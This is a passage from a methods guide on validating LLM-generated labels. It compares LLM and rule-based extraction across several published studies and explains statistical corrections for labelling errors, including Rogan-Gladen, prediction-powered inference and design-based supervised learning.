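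Two further checks guard against a bad generator, such as one that writes gloomy passages whatever the label. When the model labels its own generated passages, it must recover the label they came from, and passages generated from different labels must differ clearly in meaning. Hansen acknowledges that the checks miss one error, where a model swaps two labels when it reads and swaps them back when it writes, but considers this highly unlikely.

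Matching errors seem less unlikely when the same model both labels passages and writes them. Suppose a codebook rates injuries from 1 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), but the model reads the scale backwards. It labels a report of a fatal burn 5, writes about terrible burns when given a 5, and labels that passage 5 again. Its labels pass every check despite being reversed.

A model that doesn't count smoke inhalation as an injury will label the fire report "no". Given "no", it will write about fires that hurt nobody, and given "yes", about fires that burned people. It can tell these passages apart and label them correctly, so it passes both of the further checks. The remaining check is how similar the original report is to the invented fires that hurt nobody, which depends mostly on details like the factory, the fire crew and the time of night, and very little on one sentence about smoke.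 Even a low similarity wouldn't show what the codebook counts as an injury.

The method is better suited to labels that shape a whole passage, such as the sentiment of a news article, one of the uses Hansen illustrates. For those labels, it could help reject a prompt with little effort before anyone spends time reading. It can't replace the readers, because the rule about smoke inhalation comes from the people who wrote the codebook, and the test uses no input from them.

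## Comparing and combining LLM labels with rule-based extraction

A validation sample can also show whether a project needs an LLM at all. Rules cost almost nothing to run, so if they match the readers' labels as well as the voted labels do, they are the better choice. Often each method does better on a different part of the data, and then it makes sense to combine them.

### One sentence with a negation and a number

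Suppose a report on a factory fire contains this sentence:

> None of the 14 firefighters was hurt, but two workers inhaled smoke.

Under the codebook, the injury label is "yes" and the number injured is 2. A rule for the number might use a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes the text to look for:

`(\d+) (\w+ ){0,3}(hurt|injured|burned)`

This pattern matches a number in digits, followed by up to three words and then one of the three injury words, and returns the number. Here it matches "14 firefighters was hurt" and returns 14.

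A programmer can add a condition that rejects a match if "no", "none" or "not" appears in the five words before the number. The rule then returns nothing, because "two" is not written in digits and "inhaled smoke" is not on the list. If the programmer also makes the rule accept number words and adds "inhaled smoke" to the list, it returns 2.

The improved rule still fails on some sentences. In "Fears that 14 firefighters had been hurt proved unfounded", the negation comes after the match, so the rule returns 14. "Not only were 14 firefighters hurt" contains "not", so the rule returns nothing, although all 14 were hurt. Each case needs another exception, and a new exception can make the rule fail on a sentence it used to get right.

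An LLM receives the whole sentence and the codebook entry. It will usually connect "none" with the firefighters and "two" with the workers, without a separate instruction for each way of phrasing a negation. But it could return 0 because it doesn't count smoke inhalation, or 16 because it adds the two numbers, and either answer would pass a format check.

| | Rules | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same text always gives the same output | Responses can vary, and a new model version can change the labels |
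| Coverage | Only the phrasings that someone anticipated | Most phrasings, including new ones |
| Maintenance | Someone has to revise the patterns when the documents change | Someone has to retest the labels when the model or prompt changes |
| Tracing an error | The program can show which pattern matched which words | A quotation or explanation may help, but may not show what produced the answer |

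*Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data* lists ease of auditing as one of the main advantages of rules. The main disadvantage is the work of writing them. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* estimates that the rules for classifying how a disease behaves took about two months of full-time work, and those for the patient's age at diagnosis another two weeks. The GPT-4 prompt took about a day. GPT-4 found every age at diagnosis, while the rules found 78%, but GPT-4 also returned more wrong ages when the results were combined for each patient.

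### Rules, LLMs and a hybrid on 2,923 CT reports

*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. The study used 2,923 reports, one per patient, from 14 German hospitals. Radiologists had written the reports with a template that offered fixed options for 14 fields, such as whether there was an embolism and where. They could edit the text afterwards, and their edits often made extraction rules that relied on an exact match fail.

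The rules accepted a field if its text exactly matched one permitted value and passed some consistency checks. Of the 40,922 fields, they marked 146 as missing and 769 as invalid. A field was invalid if the report contained information the rules could not convert. Fink and colleagues also gave the reports to 22 LLMs, 18 of them open-weight and four from OpenAI. A hybrid method kept every value the rules had accepted and used an LLM only for the invalid fields.

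| Method | F1 | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| LLM alone, median of 22 | 0.95 | 98.8% |
| LLM alone, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 99.4% |
| LLM alone, Falcon3-10b | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Hybrid, median of 22 | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The hybrid did well even with an average LLM. Only 420 reports had an invalid field, so the hybrid needed 85.6% fewer requests than using an LLM alone. It took about an hour, while one radiologist would have needed about 32 hours. Falcon3-10b had a higher F1 than the radiologists but the same share of correct fields, so whether the best LLMs beat the radiologists depends on the measure.

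These scores depend on how Fink and colleagues built the reference labels. Two radiologists read the 769 invalid fields without seeing the LLMs' answers. They found a clear value for 647 and left the other 122 as invalid. For the remaining 40,000 or so fields, the reference label is the value the rules accepted.

The rules therefore cannot be counted as wrong on any field they accepted. Suppose a report still has the template's line "perfusion deficit: none", but a radiologist has described a small deficit elsewhere. The rules would accept "none", and an LLM that noticed the added description would lose a point. The F1 of 0.81, however, makes the rules look worse than they were in practice, because every error was in a field the rules had flagged, so a researcher would have known to check it.

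The hybrid gets the same advantage as the rules. It uses the LLM's answers on the invalid fields, so almost all of its lead over the LLM alone must come from the accepted fields, where its answer matches the reference label by construction. It leads Falcon3-10b by 0.3 percentage points, or about 120 fields.

To check the accepted values, Fink and colleagues compared a random sample of 400 with labels that the eight radiologists had chosen independently. All but one matched, and the exception was a radiologist's mistake. When a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the 95% interval for the error rate extends to about 3/*n*, which here is 0.75%. The rules were therefore very accurate on fields like these. But 0.75% of the accepted fields is about 300, more than the 120 that separate the hybrid from Falcon3-10b, so we can't tell from the audit which of the two was better.

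The audit also covered only reports in which the rules had accepted every field. The 420 reports with an invalid field contain about 5,000 accepted fields, and an edit that made one field invalid could easily have changed the meaning of another. A better check would have radiologists read the accepted fields on which a good LLM disagreed with the rules, along with a random sample of the others. There would be few disagreements to read, since by the study's figures Falcon3-10b disagreed with the reference on only about 200 fields in total.

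The most trustworthy result is for the 647 fields that the rules failed on and the radiologists could read. The median open-weight model matched the radiologists' value on 88.1% of these fields, and the median OpenAI model on 91.9%.

### A vibration test with a changed layout

The CT reports all came from one template. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the layout changes. Before launch, engineers shake a satellite's solar array to check that it can withstand vibration. They reduce the shaking at frequencies where part of the structure would otherwise move too violently. A program calculates these reductions from settings in the Chinese-language test records.

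Wu and colleagues wrote regular expressions to extract 76 fields from an excerpt of the records. They also had two LLMs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, extract the same fields at temperature 0. The table gives the F1 over 224 facts.

| Version of the records | Rules | DeepSeek | Qwen-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt that the rules were written for | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Complete records | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
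| Excerpt with new wording and units | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Excerpt with new headings, date formats and table separators | 0.126 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The new layout contained the same facts, but the rules extracted only about 15 of the 224. Those 15 were all correct and the other fields were empty, so the output was obviously incomplete. Rules can also fail less visibly. With the new wording and units, about 3 of the 206 facts they extracted were wrong.

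The LLMs made few errors, but most of Qwen-plus's errors were plausible values. In the records, the structure's response must stay below 65 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Qwen-plus also gave 65 g as the threshold for aborting the test, which the records don't include. The actual abort thresholds in the measurement files were about 82 g and 130 g. In three cases, Qwen-plus gave the order of testing for one half of the array as X, Y, Z instead of X, Z, Y.

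A majority vote probably wouldn't have corrected the wrong abort threshold, which appeared in all five versions of the input (the fifth was the excerpt split into four parts) and so looks like a systematic error. Voting might have corrected the error in the order of testing, because that answer changed when Wu and colleagues repeated the same request.

### Checks that stop plausible values

Wu and colleagues put six automatic checks between the LLMs' output and the program that uses it.

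| Check | What it requires | Example of an error it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A readable value with a stated unit | A limit with no unit |
| Physical limits | Values that are possible together, such as a response limit between 1 and 20 times the strongest input | A limit of 650 g instead of 65 g |
| Quotes | A word-for-word quote from the records that supports the value | A limit of 56 g instead of 65 g |
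| Second model | The same value from the other LLM, within 1% for numbers | A missing axis |
| Measurement files | Agreement with the files recorded during the test | The wrong number of test runs |
| Range of use | Settings within 2% of those used to train the program's prediction model | A test level of 7 g instead of 8 g |

By default, a value must match the other model's and pass the checks on units, physical limits, measurement files and range of use. If the models disagree, the measurement files and the quote can determine which value to use. The program stops if a value that the calculation needs fails, but flags any other failed value and continues.

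The two LLMs produced 20 sets of values, ten with supporting quotes and ten without. Without the checks, 16 of these sets gave exactly the right result, three differed only by rounding, and one gave a wrong result with no warning. The wrong result occurred because Qwen-plus had copied accelerations in metres per second squared and labelled them as g, which made them almost ten times too large. The checks stopped this error, and a second request for the affected fields returned the right values. With that correction and a fix for the rounding, all 20 sets gave the right result. Wu and colleagues also planted 19 errors. The checks stopped all 16 that affected the calculation and flagged the other three.

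Requiring quotes does little to catch omissions. If the records list the axes X, Y and Z and a model returns only X and Y, both can have genuine quotes, and no quote is needed for Z because it isn't in the output. Wu and colleagues tried a looser policy that accepted a value if either its quote or the other model's output supported it, and left out the measurement files. This policy accepted two planted errors, the missing Z axis and a list with one aborted run instead of two. In both cases, the quotes were genuine and only the other model's output showed that something was missing.

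A genuine quote can also be accepted as evidence for the wrong field. The basic quote check accepted the sentence about the response limit as evidence for the abort threshold because it contained "65 g". After seeing this error, Wu and colleagues added a rule that the quote must mention aborting, so the quote check would probably do less well on new records.

The quote check also removed many correct values. Across the ten sets with quotes, it emptied 61 fields, 53 of which had been correct, usually because the model had shortened its quote or left part of it out. On the new layout, the check removed 20 of DeepSeek's values, all correct. A failed quote is therefore a good reason to ask the model again or have a person check the value, but not to delete it. Wu and colleagues later accepted quotes with gaps if every fragment appeared in the records in the right order.

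Asking one model to review the other's answers was less reliable than comparing two independent extractions. DeepSeek found five of Qwen-plus's seven known errors and flagged no correct fields as wrong. Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and flagged 13 correct fields as wrong. Comparing extractions still misses any error that both models make.

The perfect final score comes from a single test campaign. Wu and colleagues developed the checks on the same records, and a coding agent helped prepare the correct answers. The checks are easy to adapt, however. For the fire reports, a program could reject an injury count higher than the reported number of people at the scene, require a quote that mentions the injury, and compare two models' lists of fires to find any that one model missed.

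### Why the results go both ways

Four other studies show how much the result depends on the task. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) labelled the public summaries that explain why the US regulator authorised certain medical devices. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used reports from a German memory clinic to decide whether patients could receive lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) extracted equipment failures from synthetic maintenance orders for a rice-processing plant. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026) looked for mentions of physical activity in short notes that Austrian patients sent to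 their care team.

| Documents | What the score measures | Rules | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device summaries | Agreement with people on whether a device was tested at several sites | 72% | 94% (GPT-4.1) |
| Memory-clinic reports | Patients put in the right eligibility class | 80% | 94% (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Synthetic maintenance orders | Type of failure correct | 88.9% | 55.4% (gpt-oss-120b) |
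| Telehealth notes | F1 for detecting a type of activity | 0.96 | 0.74 (Mistral 7B) |

The other measures mostly show the same pattern. In the device study, GPT-4.1 did better than the rules on nine of the ten attributes, and the rules did better only on whether a device covered a new body part. In the maintenance orders, the rules did better on all five fields that Raj compared. The model gpt-oss-120b did better than the rules on the clinic reports but worse on the maintenance orders. Raj ran it with low reasoning effort, which may have hurt its performance, but the tasks and the rules also differed a great deal.

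One difference is how varied the text is. Doctors at the memory clinic write in ordinary prose and have many ways of saying that a scan showed no bleeding. The rules missed some of these, treated suspected diagnoses as confirmed, and sometimes extracted the laboratory's reference range instead of the patient's result. The telehealth notes are much more uniform. Patients nearly always wrote their heart rate in the same form, such as "100-120 Puls", and the regular expressions found all 105 heart rates with no false positives. Mistral 7B, which is now old, made mistakes even with simple numbers, such as reading "6, 73 Km" as 673 kilometres.

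The schema matters too, because rules often contain decisions that the prompt leaves out. Wiesmüller and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 100 synthetic notes, and it missed 6 of the 24 notes with a type of activity. Five of these were about housework or gardening, which the regular expressions counted as physical activity but which weren't among the examples in the prompt. In the maintenance orders, many real failures carried the label "Preventive", because Raj had copied a common mistake in plant records. The LLM took the label literally and classified the failures as planned work. A sentence in the prompt might have prevented many of these errors.

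The biggest difference may be how much work went into the rules. Li and colleagues chose lists of phrases from prior knowledge. Their rules counted a summary as describing a test at several sites if it contained a phrase such as "multiple hospitals" or "multicenter", so they could miss one that only named three hospitals. Wiesmüller and colleagues wrote 54 patterns for types of activity, based on long experience with such notes, and report that this took longer than writing the prompts. Raj wrote the rules' vocabulary alongside the program that generated the test data, and expects lower accuracy on real orders.

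In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) show how much this work can change the result. They tried to extract the passage describing the crime from 400 Slovak criminal verdicts. A short list of opening and closing phrases found a passage in 40.5% of the verdicts. The courts often put spaces between the letters of key words, and file conversion had added more stray spaces. Patterns that allowed for this, with 40 possible openings, found a passage in 97%. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 found one in 98.75%. A comparison using only the short list would have suggested that the LLM finds passages in more than twice as many verdicts as rules can.

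Error analysis also improves prompts. In *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes*, Llama 3.1 8B reached an overall F1 of 0.965 on the side effects of a group of cancer drugs, using a prompt based on an analysis of errors. With a plain prompt, it scored only 0.727 on heart failure, compared with 0.854 for a much smaller model trained for the task.

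The memory-clinic study is the fairest of these comparisons because Miklitz and colleagues developed the rules and the prompts on the same 97 reports and tested both on 99 others. On the new reports, the rules' accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and the LLM's from 96% to 94%. Fixed patterns seem to work better on the documents used to develop them than on new ones, as also happened with the vibration records.

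### Ways to combine rules and LLMs

The simplest hybrid applies rules first and uses an LLM only for what they leave blank, as Fink and colleagues did. This saves requests, but the LLM can't correct a wrong value that the rules accepted. Bendová and colleagues found a passage in 99.5% of verdicts with this design, and 92.0% of passages closely matched the human version, compared with 91.75% for the LLM alone, a difference of one verdict. The LLM wasn't given the passages that the rules had cut off in the wrong place.

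This design also replaces some missing values with wrong ones, which are harder to notice. Suppose the rules return a value for 900 of 1,000 fields and 891 of those are correct. If an LLM fills the other 100 and gets 90 right, the number of correct values rises from 891 to 981, but the number of undetected errors also rises from 9 to 19. Similarly, the hybrid's most common error on the CT reports was to choose a specific value for a field that the radiologists had found too unclear to label. The LLM should therefore have a "cannot tell" option, and the dataset should record which method supplied each value.

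Raj uses the LLM as a second reader instead. In the first version, the LLM could override the rules, which removed 99 real failures from the data. In the final version, the program keeps the rules' value when the two disagree, but lowers that value's confidence score so that a person will review it sooner. The LLM can also fill certain empty fields, which raised accuracy for repair type from 93% to 95%. This design can expose silent errors in the rules, but the LLM has to read every document.

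In the reverse order, an LLM extracts the facts and a fixed program applies the decision rules. In the memory-clinic study, gpt-oss-120b extracted diagnoses, test results and medication, and a program then applied the criteria for lecanemab. If a patient is misclassified, a doctor can see whether a fact or a criterion was wrong. For passages of text, Bendová and colleagues replaced the LLM's output with the closest matching passage in the verdict to keep small copying errors out of the dataset.

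An LLM can also help write the rules, as in *RuleChef* (2026), and people can then read and edit them. But repeating this process can produce a different set of rules, and the F1 varied by about 3 points between runs.

### A comparison that would measure what voting adds

Most of these studies used a single LLM response for each item, so they don't measure what voting adds to an LLM or to a hybrid. A researcher could find out by running the rules once on a set of held-out documents and collecting five responses for each document. This is enough to compare five methods:

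| Method | Where its labels come from |
|---|---|
| Rules | The single run |
| One response | Each of the five responses scored separately, then averaged |
| Vote | The majority of the same five responses |
| Hybrid with one response | The rules' value where there is one, otherwise one response, averaged over the five |
| Hybrid with a vote | The rules' value where there is one, otherwise the majority |

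The effect of voting is the difference between the vote and one response without rules, and between the two hybrids with rules. Voting may well have a larger effect, for better or worse, on each field the LLM fills in a hybrid, because those fields tend to be the difficult ones.

The rule writers and prompt writers should work from the same development documents and have about the same amount of time. Two readers should then label every field in the held-out documents, including the fields that the rules filled. The researcher should count each method's correct values, wrong values and blanks separately, because two methods with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many wrong values they produce. Testing both methods on a second set of documents, from a later year or another source, would show how well each works when the documents change.

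A hybrid that uses a vote can average less than one LLM response per document. In the CT study, the rules could not convert a field in 14.4% of the reports. Requesting five responses for only those reports would take 0.72 requests per report overall.

Because every method labels the same documents, only those on which two methods differ affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number of documents that only the first method labels correctly, *c* the number that only the second does, and *n* the total:

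difference in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose that on 1,000 documents, the hybrid alone is right on 30 and the vote alone on 18. The hybrid is 1.2 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6 points, so even 1,000 documents would not be enough to tell which is better. If each document has several fields, the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole documents, as Fink and colleagues did.

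## Bias in results computed from the labels

Researchers usually count the labels, compare them across groups or use them in a regression. Even a low error rate in the labels can produce a large error in these results.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 news reports, or 2%, describe a factory fire that injured someone. The voted labels have a sensitivity (also called recall) of 95%, so 95% of these reports get a "yes". They have a specificity of 97%, so 97% of the other 9,800 get a "no". The labels then include 190 correct "yes" labels and 294 incorrect ones. About 97% of all the labels are correct, but the measured rate is 4.84%, more than twice the true rate.

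The same arithmetic works for any rate:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0484 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0184 / 0.92, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM labels and notes that it is exact when both error rates are known.

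The size and direction of the bias depend on how common the label is. With the same two error rates, a true rate of 37.5% would be measured correctly, because there would be as many false positives as false negatives. A true rate of 80% would be measured as 76.6%.

The error rates are estimates, and the corrected rate can be far off when the label is rare. If the researcher estimated the specificity as 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%, and at 98% it would be 3.1%. Finding 12 false positives in 400 reports without an injury doesn't rule out any of these values, because that result is compatible with a specificity from 94.8% to 98.4%. At 94.8%, the corrected rate is below zero. The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because "yes" labels are then about as common among reports of real injuries as among other reports.

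*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which an LLM checked the work of AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the corrected rate cannot be above zero, whatever the sensitivity, so a researcher who gets this result has to rely on the human labels.

### When errors differ between groups

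The correction above uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset. Comparisons go wrong when the error rates differ between the groups.

Suppose that 10% of fires at steelworks and 10% of fires at foam factories injure someone. Smoke inhalation is the only injury in 10% of the harmful steelworks fires and 50% of the harmful foam factory fires. The model has a 0.3 chance of answering "yes" to a report where smoke inhalation is the only injury, and a 0.9 chance if there was any other injury. To keep the example simple, assume it never answers "yes" when nobody was injured.

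| | Steelworks | Foam factories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| One response | 8.4% | 6.0% | 2.4 points |
| Vote of five | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited votes | 9.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 points |

The labels make steelworks look more dangerous than the other group, although the two are equally dangerous. Voting makes the labels slightly more accurate but the comparison worse, because it removes occasional errors from both groups and makes the error on smoke inhalation more consistent. With 5,000 reports per group and a vote of five, the usual 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2.3 to 4.3 points, so the false difference would appear statistically significant.

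The same error can hide a real difference. If 15% of foam fires injured someone, the vote of five would give 8.7%, slightly below the steelworks' 9.1%.

Labels can give the correct overall rate and still bias an estimated difference between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where the labels are slightly too high in one and too low in the other by the same amount. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice that amount.

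Such errors are a known problem in automated labelling. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) cites a 2019 finding that systems for detecting toxic language were twice as likely to wrongly flag a message as offensive when it came from a racial minority. Anyone who used those labels to compare how politely different groups write would have measured the systems' bias along with any real difference in politeness.

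Comparisons between time periods can be biased too. If a researcher labels the 2025 reports with a new model or a reworded prompt, the change in the labels can look like a trend in the reports. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested rewordings of one prompt with the same meaning. Swapping in synonyms moved the results by only about 3 percentage points, but the version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. Labelling one sample of reports with both setups would show how much of a trend comes from the change in setup.

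### How often model labels change a conclusion

The largest test of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether UK Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted an error when the LLM labels and the human labels led to different conclusions about whether a difference was statistically significant, or about its direction.

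GPT-4o, the best model in the test, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues add these three rates and divide by two, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference in the human labels. The resulting risk is 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models, which is barely better than the 53% for random labels.

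Accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. On one task with 489 essays, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. High agreement among the human annotators did not predict a low risk. Even when an analysis using GPT-4o's labels correctly found a significant difference, its estimate of the size was off by 40% on average.

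Part of the risk comes from how the test defines an error. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion changes although the evidence is almost the same. False positives were most common in such borderline cases, where they reached nearly 70%. But errors were still frequent far from the threshold, and the estimates changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

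All the models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* later tested 64 prompts on each model and found that labels for such texts generally varied more from prompt to prompt, so the labels in an ordinary dataset may depend more on the prompt.

Baumann and colleagues used single responses at temperature 0, limited to 20 tokens, so the models had almost no room to reason. At these settings, a majority vote over repeated responses would mostly have returned the same labels and would not have prevented many of these errors.

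#### Choosing a configuration for its result

The 31% to 50% range covers accidental errors, in which a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt but gets a misleading result. Someone who tries many configurations and keeps the one with the desired result can get misleading results far more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Of the real differences, 98% were hidden by at least one combination and 68% were reversed by at least one. Even when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, at least one combination created a false difference in 70% of cases and hid a real one in 68%.

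A published result from one configuration looks the same in both cases. Between these cases, a researcher without bad intentions may keep revising the prompt until the results look plausible. The best protection is to choose the model and prompt by their accuracy on human-labelled items before computing the result, and to record every configuration tried. Running the analysis with several reasonable configurations also helps, since a result that appears with only one of them deserves little trust.

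#### Which remedies worked

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and none of the model's lowered it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction method in which people label the texts the model is most likely to get wrong, lowered it to the intended 5%, also with 100 human labels.

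The share of real differences that went undetected was up to 60 percentage points higher with the corrections than with the uncorrected labels, because confidence intervals that account for labelling errors are wider. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

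Surprisingly, ignoring the model worked best, probably in part because of the test's design. No dataset had more than 10,000 texts, and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of one. In the smaller datasets, the sample therefore contained many of the labels that defined the right answer. A researcher with 48,000 reports and 400 human labels has more to gain from a correction.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

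Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that 10,000 voted labels give "yes" for 12% of reports. People label a separate random sample of 400, and comparing their labels with the voted ones reveals 16 false positives and 4 false negatives. The voted labels are therefore too high by 12 reports in 400, or 3 percentage points:

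corrected rate = 12% − (16 − 4)/400 = 9%

For the standard error, each report in the sample scores 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct label. These scores have a variance of 20/400 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The voted labels have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056.

standard error = √(0.0491/400 + 0.1056/10,000) = 1.15 percentage points

If the readers found injuries in 36 of the 400 reports, the human sample alone would also give 9%, but with a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/400), or 1.43 points. Matching a standard error of 1.15 points with human labels alone would take about 614 reports. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 checks, so even an unlimited number of voted labels would reduce the standard error only to 1.11 points.

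The uncorrected estimate of 12% has a standard error of 0.32 points, so its 95% interval is narrow, from 11.4% to 12.6%, but it doesn't include 9%.

The method can make things worse if the voted labels contain many errors compared with the number of real cases. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with a weight, λ, for the model's labels:

corrected rate = λ × (model's rate in the large set) + (human rate in the sample) − λ × (model's rate in the sample)

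At λ = 0, this uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1, it is the original method. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, and the best weight never gives a higher variance than the human labels alone. The table applies it to the example above and to the rare label from the start of this section, again with 10,000 voted labels and a human sample of 400.

| True rate | Human labels alone | Original method | Best weight |
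|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.43 points | 1.15 points | 0.98 points (λ = 0.63) |
| 2% | 0.70 points | 0.89 points | 0.57 points (λ = 0.38) |

For the rare label, the original method is worse than ignoring the model, even though 97% of the model's labels are correct, so the weighted version is the safer default. Researchers normally estimate the weight from the same data, which weakens the guarantee in small samples.

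These figures are valid only if the 400 reports are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000, and the same model, prompt and voting rule labelled both. The researcher must not have used the sample to write the prompt. The readers' labels must be correct, and the sample must contain enough errors for the normal approximation to work. To compare steelworks with foam factories, the researcher needs human labels for each group, because correcting the overall rate doesn't correct the estimated difference between groups.

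#### Unequal samples and regressions

The validation sample described earlier was not a simple random one, because the researcher read a larger share of the small groups. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, handles such samples and also works for regressions. It gives every report a new value:

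value = prediction + (readers' label − prediction) / (chance that the report was selected for reading)

The second term applies only to reports that people read. In that sample, 960 reports had a voted "yes", and people read 200 of them and found 50 mislabelled. Each report's chance of selection was 200/960, so dividing by it means multiplying by 4.8. If the prediction is the voted label, the 760 unread reports and the 150 confirmed ones each get a value of 1. Each of the 50 mislabelled reports gets 1 + (0 − 1) × 4.8 = −3.8. The sum is 760 + 150 − 190 = 720, the same estimate of real injuries as before.

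The researcher can use these values as the outcome in a regression because they are right on average, even though a value of −3.8 makes no sense as a label for one report. The prediction usually comes from a statistical model trained on the human-labelled reports. The method trains the model on one part of the sample and applies it to another, so that no report influences its own prediction. The intervals are narrower with good predictions and wider with bad ones, but bad predictions don't add bias.

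Each item's chance of being selected for human review must be known and above zero. If people review only the items with split votes, the unanimous items have no chance of selection and the method can't correct their errors. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% of the labels were correct, but without a correction, the 95% confidence intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

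The vote counts can make the correction more efficient. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found a benefit in keeping an LLM's probability for each label instead of only the most probable label. Vote shares probably offer some of the same benefit, because a label with three votes out of five is more likely to be wrong than one with five.

Both methods assume that the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* by Chew and Williams (2026) relaxes this assumption for the common case where two readers label a sample and an expert decides the labels for some of the items. The expert's decisions correct the readers' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's. The expert can review most of the disagreements, but must also review a random share of the items on which the readers agreed, because both readers can make the same mistake. In tests where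 the readers' labels contained useful information, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The target is still the label the expert's procedure would give, so the method doesn't correct for a codebook that omits smoke inhalation.

### A benchmark audit with too many "yes" labels

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used an LLM to check about 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They wanted to know whether any benchmark meets all their criteria for use in government. The model was gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0, without voting. The researchers also labelled 54 of the papers themselves and compared how often each criterion received a "yes":

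| Criterion | Human | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a process of linked tasks | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Uses realistic tasks | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Concerns the public sector | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reports cost | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Reports fairness | 8.8% | 9.1% |

Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that no benchmark meets all the criteria. They argue that the LLM's errors don't undermine this conclusion, because it generally gave more "yes" labels than people did. The reasoning is sound for the first two criteria, since extra "yes" labels make it easier for a benchmark to pass. But the LLM gave fewer "yes" labels than people did for public-sector relevance and for cost, so it could have wrongly excluded a benchmark that qualified. These criteria matter most, because few benchmarks concerned the public sector and only one paper reported both cost and fairness.

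The percentages seem to be based on roughly 33 papers. If so, the gap is only about three papers for the public sector and one for cost. The main finding may well be right. People could check it directly by reading every paper that failed on just one or two criteria.

The 54 papers can't be used to correct the rates for all 1,300 because Rystrøm and colleagues chose them to include at least two papers in every category, and then used them to refine the prompt over three rounds. Both choices were reasonable for writing a codebook, but a correction would need a new random sample.

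### Scoring AI systems against voted labels

Errors in the labels cause a different problem when the labels serve as the answer key for other AI systems. If there are two possible labels, a system matches the voted label when both are right and also when both are wrong:

score = 1 − (error rate of the voted labels) − (error rate of the system) + 2 × (share of items on which both are wrong)

A system therefore gains by making the same errors as the labeller. Suppose that the voted labels are wrong on 100 of 1,000 reports:

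| System | True accuracy | Errors shared with the voted labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, related to the labelling model | 88% | 80 | 94% |
| B, unrelated | 92% | 10 | 84% |
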